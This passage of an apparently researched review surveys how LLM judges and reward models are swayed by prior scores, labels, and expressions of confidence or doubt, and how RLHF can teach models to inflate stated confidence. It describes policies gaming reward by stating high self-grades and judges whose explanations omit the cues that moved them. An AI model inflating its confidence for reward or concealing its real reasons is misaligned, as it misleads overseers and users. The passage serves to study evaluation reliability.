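The design also cannot separate the effect of the prior score from that of the other metadata. The third condition added an attempt number and changed the layout of the block, and a judge might infer three failures from "Attempt: 4" alone. The revision note alone accounted for 0.20 of the 0.64 points that GPT-4.1 took off the creative-writing text. A cleaner experiment would keep the block the same and replace the prior score with an irrelevant number, such as a document ID.

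### Wrong labels on real messages

The same researchers then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a company system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from its campaign's purpose, or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 wrongly.

On the classifier's 222 mistakes, GPT-4.1 found the right label 21.6 percent of the time with no metadata and 23.0 percent with only a revision note. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, it found the right one only 11.3 percent of the time. The revision note alone did not lower accuracy here, so the wrong label is the most likely cause of the drop.

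When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label in 65.8 percent of cases before seeing the classifier's label and in 81.5 percent after. Seeing the label removed 46 percent of the original disagreement, by the same calculation used for human annotators. That is about as much as GPT-4's suggestions removed among the policy experts.

For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier judgment. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without metadata, it switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.2 percent).

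These random labels removed only about 8 percent of the disagreement, far less than the classifier's real mistakes did. The messages the classifier got wrong were probably harder, which would explain some of the gap. Real mistakes also tend to be more plausible than random labels. If that contributes to the gap, experiments with random scores could understate the effect of a wrong self-grade, which comes from the same misunderstanding as the answer it describes.

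Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only wrong labels, so their results show the harm from seeing labels but none of the benefit. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages, slightly fewer than the classifier it was meant to check. If it had seen the classifier's real labels, it would have gotten 23 fewer right among the messages the classifier got wrong. To make up for that, correct labels would have had to raise its accuracy on the other messages from 76 to 87 percent, which is quite possible but untested.

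### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two instructions that might keep the metadata from influencing GPT-4.1's score for the summary. One told the judge to reason about each grading criterion before giving a score, and the other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Instruction | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change | Effect of each extra point of prior score |
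|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Disregard the metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the total fall by almost half and nearly doubled the effect of the number. Going through the criteria one by one may have given the judge more chances to find the faults that a low score implies. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, which resembles the recall account of anchoring in people.

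With the warning, GPT-4.1's score no longer depended on whether the prior score was high or low, but it was still almost half a point lower whenever the prompt included the metadata. The comparison with no metadata therefore shows that the warning didn't work on this text. A developer who compared only high and low prior scores would have concluded that it worked perfectly. The warning also made the judge more generous overall, so the summary averaged just above the pass mark even with the metadata.

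The warning did help on the labelled messages. With it, GPT-4.1 was right on 74.4 percent of the 219 messages whether or not it saw a wrong label, though the label could still have changed accuracy by up to five points in either direction. The share of its correct judgments that switched to the displayed label fell from 10.2 to 4.3 percent. On the classifier's own mistakes, seeing the wrong label raised agreement with it by 7.7 percentage points with the warning, compared with 15.8 without.

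Step-by-step reasoning again gave no clear protection against wrong labels. Seeing one lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages by 5.5 points with reasoning and 7.8 points without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 was also less accurate with reasoning when it saw no label, at 68.0 percent.

One summary and one set of messages are too little evidence to show when a warning works. A warning also made little difference to the analysts of school plans, whose agreement with the model fell by only two points. Leaving the prior score out of the prompt is more dependable where the workflow allows it.

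### High scores

These experiments used only low prior scores because answers that score high are accepted and leave the revision loop. A self-grade might produce a different result because it is likely to be high and because it comes from the answer's author, whose praise deserves more suspicion than an evaluator's criticism.

The results for GPT-4.1 suggest different predictions about the effect of a high prior score. If the trend for the summary continued upwards, a prior score of 5 would raise the judge's score from 4.25 to about 4.5. If the judge instead reacted to learning of a rejection, as it seemed to on the creative-writing text, a high prior score might have no effect because it wouldn't signal a rejection.

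*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how a high score in the prompt affects a judge. The prompts included a reference answer to the same question, with a score from 1 to 5. When that score was between 1 and 4, three of the five judges tended to give similar scores to the answer they were grading. A reference with a score of 5 did not distort the scores in this way, and it produced the best agreement with human graders. It also made DeepSeek-V3 stricter, which otherwise gave more than half of the answers a 5.

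High self-grades could still be harmful, because the score in Li and colleagues' prompts belonged to a different answer. A 5 on that answer showed the judge what excellent work looks like, which made ordinary work look weaker by comparison. When a model gives its own answer a 5, the judge sees a claim about that answer's quality but has no other answer to compare it with.

General tests of numerical anchoring use both high and low numbers, but they involve factual questions rather than grading. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested had an anchoring index within or above the 0.4 to 0.6 range they give as typical for people. Larger models and models that reason before answering showed less anchoring.

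*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models on questions with factual answers. The anchors were 1.5 times too high or too low, and the prompts attributed the same numbers either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved only slightly towards the numbers described as random, while the small open model Qwen3-8B nearly copied them, with an index of 0.95. AnchorBench, another 2026 test, similarly distinguishes irrelevant anchors from plausible ones.

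Jhang also tried asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. As with warnings, the effect depended on the model. Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34, but that of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

The low figures for the best models may only mean that those models could already answer the questions. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Telling the model that it was in an anchoring experiment did not reduce the effect. The paper points out that copying the number may be sensible when the prompt contains no other information.

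Grading falls between these extremes, because a judge can read the answer but can't recall a fact that settles whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. The judge's certainty may matter more than its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers shifted toward an anchor when the models were unsure, even if they were right, but not when they were confidently wrong. The paper's own experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters suggest that high and low anchors act through largely the same internal pathways, which is some reason to expect high earlier scores to shift a judge's grade as low ones do, at least in small models.

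Newer judges still change their verdicts when told that others disagree. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as spotting unsafe or toxic text. After each judge gave a verdict, the researchers told it that three independent reviewers disagreed, though the reviewers were made up. On average, the judges changed about 27 percent of their verdicts after the first such message, compared with 2 to 9 percent when the researchers only repeated the task or made a trivial change to the prompt. The researchers had chosen items on which judges were likely to be unsure, so the rate on ordinary items would probably be lower.

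Most of the changes were for the worse, but a judge that is usually right would show the same pattern if it changed verdicts at random, so this doesn't show that the judges were especially receptive to bad advice. The invented reviewers always opposed the judge's verdict, which made them wrong whenever the judge was right. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 items and changes 27 percent of its verdicts at random, about 22 correct verdicts will become wrong and about 5 wrong ones will become correct. A fairer test would compare how often a judge changes its wrong verdicts with how often it changes its right ones, because a judge that used the reviewers' opinion well would change the wrong ones more often.

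## Language-model judges that read an answer's claims about itself

Developers can leave an earlier score out of a judge's prompt, but not an answer's opening "I'm not sure, but", because that remark is part of the text the judge has to grade. Removing it would mean rewriting the answer, and an honest warning may be one of the answer's merits.

### Words of certainty and doubt

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a test set called EMBER to measure how expressions of certainty or doubt in an answer affect judges. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's New Bing. GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of each answer, one with a phrase of certainty such as "very confidently" and one with a phrase of doubt such as "I'm not sure". The phrases were those that language models use most often,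 and people checked that the new versions read naturally. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether that version was correct.

The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right, with certainty | Right, with doubt | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
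| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Expressions of doubt in the answers made four of the five judges stricter and GPT-4-turbo slightly more lenient. The stricter judges rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones, and because most of the answers were right, their overall accuracy fell. GPT-4o's dropped from 91 to 76 percent.

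A phrase of doubt can be useful evidence to a grader who can't check the answer. But these judges had the reference answer, and the phrases had no connection with whether an answer was right, so the shift is hard to defend as a sensible use of information. Some of the phrases were strong, though. A strict grader might mark down an answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" because it could look like a refusal to commit.

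Words of certainty left judges' acceptance of an answer unchanged or lowered it a little. The same was true in a second test, where judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to an instruction. GPT-4o chose the right answer 93.3 percent of the time when neither answer expressed certainty or doubt, and 95.1 percent when only the wrong one sounded certain. When only the right answer sounded doubtful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 88.3 percent, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0 to 46.8 percent, which is worse than guessing. With these judges, a model would usually have scored best by not mentioning its confidence.

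That could distort comparisons between models. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare the answers of a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6 percent of the time, but only 22.8 percent of the time when those answers contained phrases of doubt. The judge had no reference answer, so giving weight to the doubt was more reasonable. Even so, a developer using this judge would have ranked the stronger model well below the weaker one if only the stronger model expressed doubt.

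### Newer judges

All five of those judges are now obsolete, and newer ones seem to handle doubt much better. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave judges 500 pairs of answers in which the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one sounded doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0 percent of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8 percent and gpt-oss-120b 92.4 percent. A warning about confident wording raised the two lower scores to about 96 percent. The study had no plainly worded pairs for comparison, so the wording may not explain all the remaining errors.

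The judges may have known the answers already, since the questions came from TruthfulQA, a public test set older than these models. But that can't be the whole explanation, because invented citations misled the same judges far more than a confident tone did. When Yin and colleagues gave the wrong answers invented citations instead of a confident tone, accuracy on questions from the same set was only 78.8 percent for Claude, 71.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0 for Gemma.

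Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested whether confident wording sways judges of open-ended answers, where a judge can't rely on knowing a fact. They started with pairs for which people had chosen the better answer, then made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 5.9 percent of its correct verdicts, o4-mini 10.3 percent and DeepSeek-R1 11.6 percent. Four smaller models trained specifically for grading reversed between 26.3 and 68.4 percent. Reward models also varied widely.

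Some of those reversals are probably noise. Across the twelve kinds of cue that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones, but also 291 wrong verdicts to right ones. If the cues had caused all the changes, few wrong verdicts should have become right. Prometheus-7B, the most easily swayed of the specialised judges, changed 1,251 right verdicts to wrong ones and 352 wrong verdicts to right ones, which is much better evidence that the cues influenced its verdicts.

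Whether a confident tone should count also depends on the task. Every model tested in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) scored hedged interview answers lower than confident ones. The averages were 2.61 for hedged answers and 3.28 for confident ones. An employer might want a salesperson to sound confident but would have less reason to want that from an accountant.

### Another model's recommendation

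An answer can also come with an argument that it is correct. In *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024) had one model, the advocate, recommend an answer to a multiple-choice question, with or without an explanation. A second model, the judge, then chose an answer. The judges were Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon, all long out of date. The study is only partly a test of self-assessment. The advocate supported its own recommendation, but the researchers had chosen that answer for it, and the judge answered the question instead of grading the advocate's answer.

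The advocate argued for every option in turn, and the researchers measured how often the judge went along:

influence = times the judge chose the recommended answer / times the advocate recommended an answer

A judge that ignored the advocate would choose the same option each time. The advocate would recommend that option once per round, so the judge's influence score would be 50 percent with two options and 25 percent with four. A judge that always chose the recommended option would score 100 percent.

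Influence was high for all three judges. They followed wrong recommendations least often on the subjects where they were most accurate without help, but the measure produces some of this pattern by itself. On two-option questions, a judge that ignores the advocate and is right 90 percent of the time will still "follow" 10 percent of the wrong recommendations. One that ignores the advocate and is right 60 percent of the time will "follow" 40 percent of them, so it will look four times as easily influenced even though neither judge was influenced.

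Explanations slightly reduced the advocate's influence, perhaps because a bad argument gave the judge something to reject, but judges still followed wrong recommendations with explanations very often. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that grade answers about images. With the image, question and answer unchanged, ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgments about as much on average as deliberately persuasive ones.

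Anagnostidis and Bulian also varied the advocate's stated expertise and confidence. Judges followed expert and confident advocates more, but the differences were small compared with the effect of having a recommendation at all. The advocate argued for wrong answers as readily as right ones, so its confidence was no evidence that an answer was right. As with the random prior scores, the judge could not learn this from the prompt.

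Most instructions meant to reduce the influence failed, including telling the judge to be highly critical. Reasoning step by step helped Mixtral and Llama 2 but made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to a prior score. Showing judges explanations for several options helped them tell good ones from bad, but they were still less accurate than with no explanations.

A judge that can check the facts may still defer to a false assessment. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to a database both confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred correctly. One had also read a false assessment attributed to an expert, and it still graded the transfer as a failure.

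### "Your own" and "another model's"

When a model grades its own earlier work, the prompt may include a label identifying whose work it is. The label isn't a self-assessment, because it doesn't describe the work's quality, but it could still affect the grade. Chae, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using material that had no writing style to recognise. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 selections in all.

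The same ten models then acted as judges and rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. After a round without labels, the researchers paired selections a judge had made with other models' selections that it had rated about equally. The judge then rated each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as another language model's, so half of the labels were false.

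| Who really made the selection | Average score when labelled "your own" | Average score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points. This is strong evidence that the label affected the judges, because they were rating identical selections. The true source made no detectable difference, which mainly suggests that the pairing worked, since it should have removed any difference in quality between sources.

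All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled "your own" than to work labelled as someone else's. Compared with the unlabelled round, six judges raised their scores under the "your own" label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as someone else's.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed the largest label effect, at 0.65 points in favour of "your own", yet in the unlabelled round it rated its own selections 0.90 points lower than those of other models. A model whose work is usually good might have some reason to treat "your own" as a good sign, but that doesn't explain this result.

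The effect was smaller and less uniform when Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals. On a ten-point scale, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The effect may be weaker still on questions with a right answer. Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review earlier verdicts, mostly on such questions, and told it the verdicts were either its own or another model's. The label changed its accuracy by no more than 0.8 points on any of seven kinds of test.

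### When uncertainty looks like favouritism

The effect of a label naming an answer's author is different from a judge's preference for its own unlabelled writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called this preference "self-enhancement bias", and later papers usually call it self-preference. It would matter for self-grades because a model that favours its own answers will also grade them too generously.

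But a judge may choose its own answers because they are better. Researchers therefore began to count only the cases where the judge chose its own answer even though the other was better. This count can still mislead, because models tend to give worse answers to questions they find hard, and they are also unsure when judging answers to those questions. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right, and guesses, will choose the wrong one half the time, whoever wrote it.

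Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = chance of choosing its own worse answer − chance of choosing another model's equally bad answer

On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 33 percent chance of winning, lower than the 38 percent or so it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B did favour itself on a general-knowledge exam, giving its own wrong answers about 65 percent and other models' about 42 percent.

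This correction removed an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was often larger in bigger models, and the models tested were mostly from 2024, so the correction doesn't show that current judges are free of the bias.

The unlabelled round in Chae and colleagues' experiment gave a similar result with newer models. Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. This reduced the average advantage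 to 0.003 points. The judges may not have been able to recognise their own selections, so self-preference could still appear with ordinary text.

A model that misses a mistake in its own answer would probably miss the same mistake in another model's answer, so it can grade itself too generously without favouring its own work. Hiding which model wrote the answer from the judge would not fix this.

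### What judges' explanations leave out

Judges usually explain their verdicts, so a developer might be able to detect these influences by reading the explanations. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this using outside labels about where an answer came from and when it was written, not self-assessments. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of stories.

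GPT-4o chose the first explanatory answer 72 percent of the time when the labels dated that answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the same answers 42 percent of the time. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits*, a follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), tested six judges, again mostly older models. Most of them almost never mentioned the labels. But when comparing explanatory answers, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the dates in 46 percent of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57 percent. The dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, so mentioning a cue did not stop it from having an effect. When the same two judges compared stories, they mentioned the dates in 0 and 5 percent of explanations, and the dates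 shifted their choices by nearly as much.

The prompts asked for a choice and a brief reason, and the 2025 prompt listed the choice first. A judge that had to reason before choosing might reveal more. The type of cue may also matter. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, found that judges openly gave citations as a reason for preferring an answer, even when the citations were fake. A phrase of doubt is also part of the answer, so a judge might mention it more readily than a label outside the text. None of these three studies tested that, and until someone does, comparing verdicts with and without the phrase is a much better check than reading the judge's reasons.

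### People and judges given the same cues

People did better than the judges on EMBER. Lee and colleagues gave nine people 100 of the factual answers along with the reference answers, with three people assigned to each version. They judged 87.3 percent correctly both in the plain version and with phrases of certainty, and 87.0 percent with phrases of doubt, a difference of one judgment in 300. A test this small could miss a shift of a few points, but not one as large as GPT-4o's.

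The reference answers probably made the task easy for people, who only had to compare two short texts. People do respond to a model's doubt when they have little else to go on. In the puzzle experiment, hedged replies led participants, who could not see the board, to reject many more moves.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse, with labels affecting people's ratings more than models'. In the study, 505 people and three models rated the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. People gave comments with faulty reasoning an average of 2.40 without a label and 3.35 when they were labelled as human-written. Their ratings of sound comments hardly changed. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings whatever the label.

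The models were steadier than people, but without a label they distinguished sound comments from faulty ones less well. People rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than faulty ones, compared with 1.2 points for Gemini and 0.7 for each of the other two models. With the "human" label, people's gap shrank to about 0.5 points, below that of all three models.

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that both people and judges mistakenly trusted the same text more when it was labeled as human-written. The difference from Nahar and colleagues' result may come from the question each study asked. The author's identity is a natural thing to consider when deciding whether to trust a text, but it has no bearing on whether an argument is valid.

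## What happens to preference data and reward models

In RLHF, developers train a language model to score well on a reward model fitted to raters' choices, so the language model can learn to regularly make the kinds of remarks that sway raters.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model to relate the gap between two answers' scores to raters' choices. An extra term can represent raters who also respond to stated confidence:

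P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B + b(c_A − c_B))

Here r is an answer's quality, c is its stated confidence, and b is how much each point of confidence adds to the answer's appeal. If b is 0, only quality matters. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but A ends with "confidence 9/10" and B with "confidence 4/10". If b is 0.2 per point, the chance that a rater prefers A is σ(0.2 × 5) = σ(1), or about 73 percent instead of 50. B would have to be one point better in quality for raters to choose each answer equally often.

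The reward model gives each answer one score, R, and developers fit it so that σ(R_A − R_B) matches the raters' choices. Its input includes the confidence line, so the best fit to these choices is R = r + 0.2c. The developers wanted R to measure quality, r, but it also rises by 0.2 for every point of confidence, c. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 0.2 more precise.

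Next, developers train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce text that gets high rewards. Changing "4/10" to "10/10" raises the reward by 1.2, even if the answer stays the same. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which limits such changes. In theory, training with a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of one text over another by e^(reward gap/β). If the model originally gave the same answer a 9 and a 4 equally often, and β is 0.2, the odds of a 9 over a 4 become e^5, or about 148 to 1. Real training usually stops before reaching these odds, but the example shows how a 73 percent preference among raters can lead the model to choose the higher score almost every time.

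This can happen even if the raters were sensible. Perhaps the answers the original model gave a 9 were right more often than those it gave a 4, and raters who couldn't check the answers were wise to favour the 9s. Once the model gives almost every answer a 9, the number is no longer much help in judging whether an answer is right, but the reward model still scores answers higher for having it.

### How raters respond to confident and doubtful text

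The best-known evidence on raters is about confident wording, not self-grades. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers checked a subset themselves, standing in for experts.

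| Tone requested | Texts in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. They also missed more cases in which an authoritative text misrepresented the request.

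Judging from their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 texts per tone, so 12.5 and 24.6 percent represent roughly 6 and 14 errors. They also knew what they were testing. The hidden instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The experiment is therefore a less clean test than EMBER, which changed only the phrase of certainty or doubt in each answer.

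The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests that they did little checking. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two texts. Workers with so little time have a reason to rely on tone, which was misleading here.

A separate group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the texts seemed. Good texts may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did, which leaves more room for tone to affect them.

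Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of emphatic certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent. In direct comparisons, raters chose doubtful texts 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than emphatic ones.

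The human raters in these datasets therefore penalised doubt but did not favour emphatic certainty. The bias may be smaller than the counts suggest, because Zhou and colleagues did not control for answer quality. If answers that expressed doubt were wrong more often, raters had good reason to reject some of them.

Penalizing only expressions of doubt can still make a model seem overconfident, because the model learns to leave out phrases like "I'm not sure" and readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In another experiment in the same paper, participants relied on plain answers to difficult trivia questions nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the model expressed doubt, they looked up the answer instead about 90 percent of the time.

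### How reward models respond

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The reward model preferred plain openings far more strongly than the raters did. If its scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means that the plain one should win 99.7 percent of the time. If "9 percent less often" means that raters split about 54.5 to 45.5, their preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.18. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because the reward model had learned from full answers but here scored openings, where the hedge makes up most of the text.

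Leng, Huang and colleagues came closer to testing self-grades in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in which one answer is known to be better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer, choosing a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The prompt described the number as the model's confidence, from 0 to 10, that its answer was accurate or helpful.

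When two copies of an answer differed only in this confidence number, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high number. They did this for the better answer in a pair, which is reasonable, but also for the worse one. When the worse answer had the high number and the better answer had the low one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than when neither had a number.

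This shows that reward models give higher scores to responses that rate themselves highly, but not that they learned to do so from raters. As Leng and colleagues point out, the datasets used to train reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so few raters can have been anchored by one. The reward models may have generalised from raters' dislike of doubtful wording, or from an association between high numbers and quality in the text used to pretrain the language models they were built on.

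All of these models are obsolete, but newer reward models have a similar problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and several near the top of a public ranking. It compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer hedged. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average.

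The reward models' response to explicit confidence levels was more mixed. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how strongly the level a reward model preferred correlated with whether it had picked the right answer. The correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, so some newer reward models favour high confidence slightly more when it is justified, but none does so reliably.

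Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. A reward model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for hedged and direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction before the model calculated its score. The models penalised hedged answers less, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 percent.

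Doing the same for the confidence levels raised one model's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because the second model's response to confidence had contained useful information. Removing only half of the component kept the second model's correlation at 0.35. A developer would need questions with known answers to find how much to remove for each model. The study also didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so it doesn't show whether one would express doubt more accurately.

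Evidence about trained language models is less consistent. Leng and colleagues found that models stated high confidence more often after RLHF, and Zhou and colleagues found that emphatic phrases had become more common than doubtful ones. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, cites earlier work in which stated numerical confidence became better calibrated after RLHF. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence in the models it studied to a small set of internal components. It suggests that RLHF and similar training may strengthen these components, but all of the models had already been through such training.

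### Two corrections and what they achieved

Leng and colleagues tried two ways to stop RLHF from rewarding high confidence. The first retrains the reward model. Each pair of answers becomes four texts, because the researchers attach both a high and a low random confidence score to each answer. Training then minimises

−[log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) + log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))]

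The first term rewards the model for preferring high confidence on the better answer, and the second for preferring low confidence on the worse one. The method needs no new labels, but it assumes that the answer raters preferred deserves high confidence. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded authoritative, the retrained model will learn to prefer high confidence on that answer.

The second correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how developers use its score. They remove the confidence line, score the remaining answer, and compare that score with a running average:

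reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

High confidence now raises the reward only for answers that score above average. Suppose the average score is 2 and confidence runs from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9 and 2.8 if it stated 0.4. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 at 0.4.

The table shows Llama3-8B's calibration errors when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

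| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with confidence shown to the uncorrected reward model | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
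| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Ordinary RLHF lowered this model's calibration error on four of the six tests, although the paper describes calibration as getting worse. The prompts in that training never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had none to reward. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one and the reward model saw the reply, the error was higher than with ordinary RLHF on five tests. That comparison is the best evidence in the paper that rewarding a visible self-assessment inflates it. The pattern was weaker in the second model, Mistral-7B.

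Both corrections reduced the error on every test, with little change in accuracy or general chat ability. However, they did not make the confidence scores much more informative. Leng and colleagues found that, with the corrections, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one between 49 and 61 percent of the time across the six tests, where 50 percent is chance.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared anchor

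Developers often collect several ratings for each answer because single ratings are unreliable. But a majority vote can strengthen an influence that all the raters share, as in the earlier example of five annotators who saw the same proposed label. Here, each rater has a 73 percent chance of choosing the more confident of two equally good answers, and a majority of five has an 88 percent chance of choosing it.

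For scores, a formula gives the number of independent raters that a panel is worth. Suppose each rater's error has variance s², and any two raters' errors have a correlation of q. The variance of the average of n ratings is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)q) / n

With independent raters it would be s²/n. The panel is therefore as accurate as this many independent raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)q)

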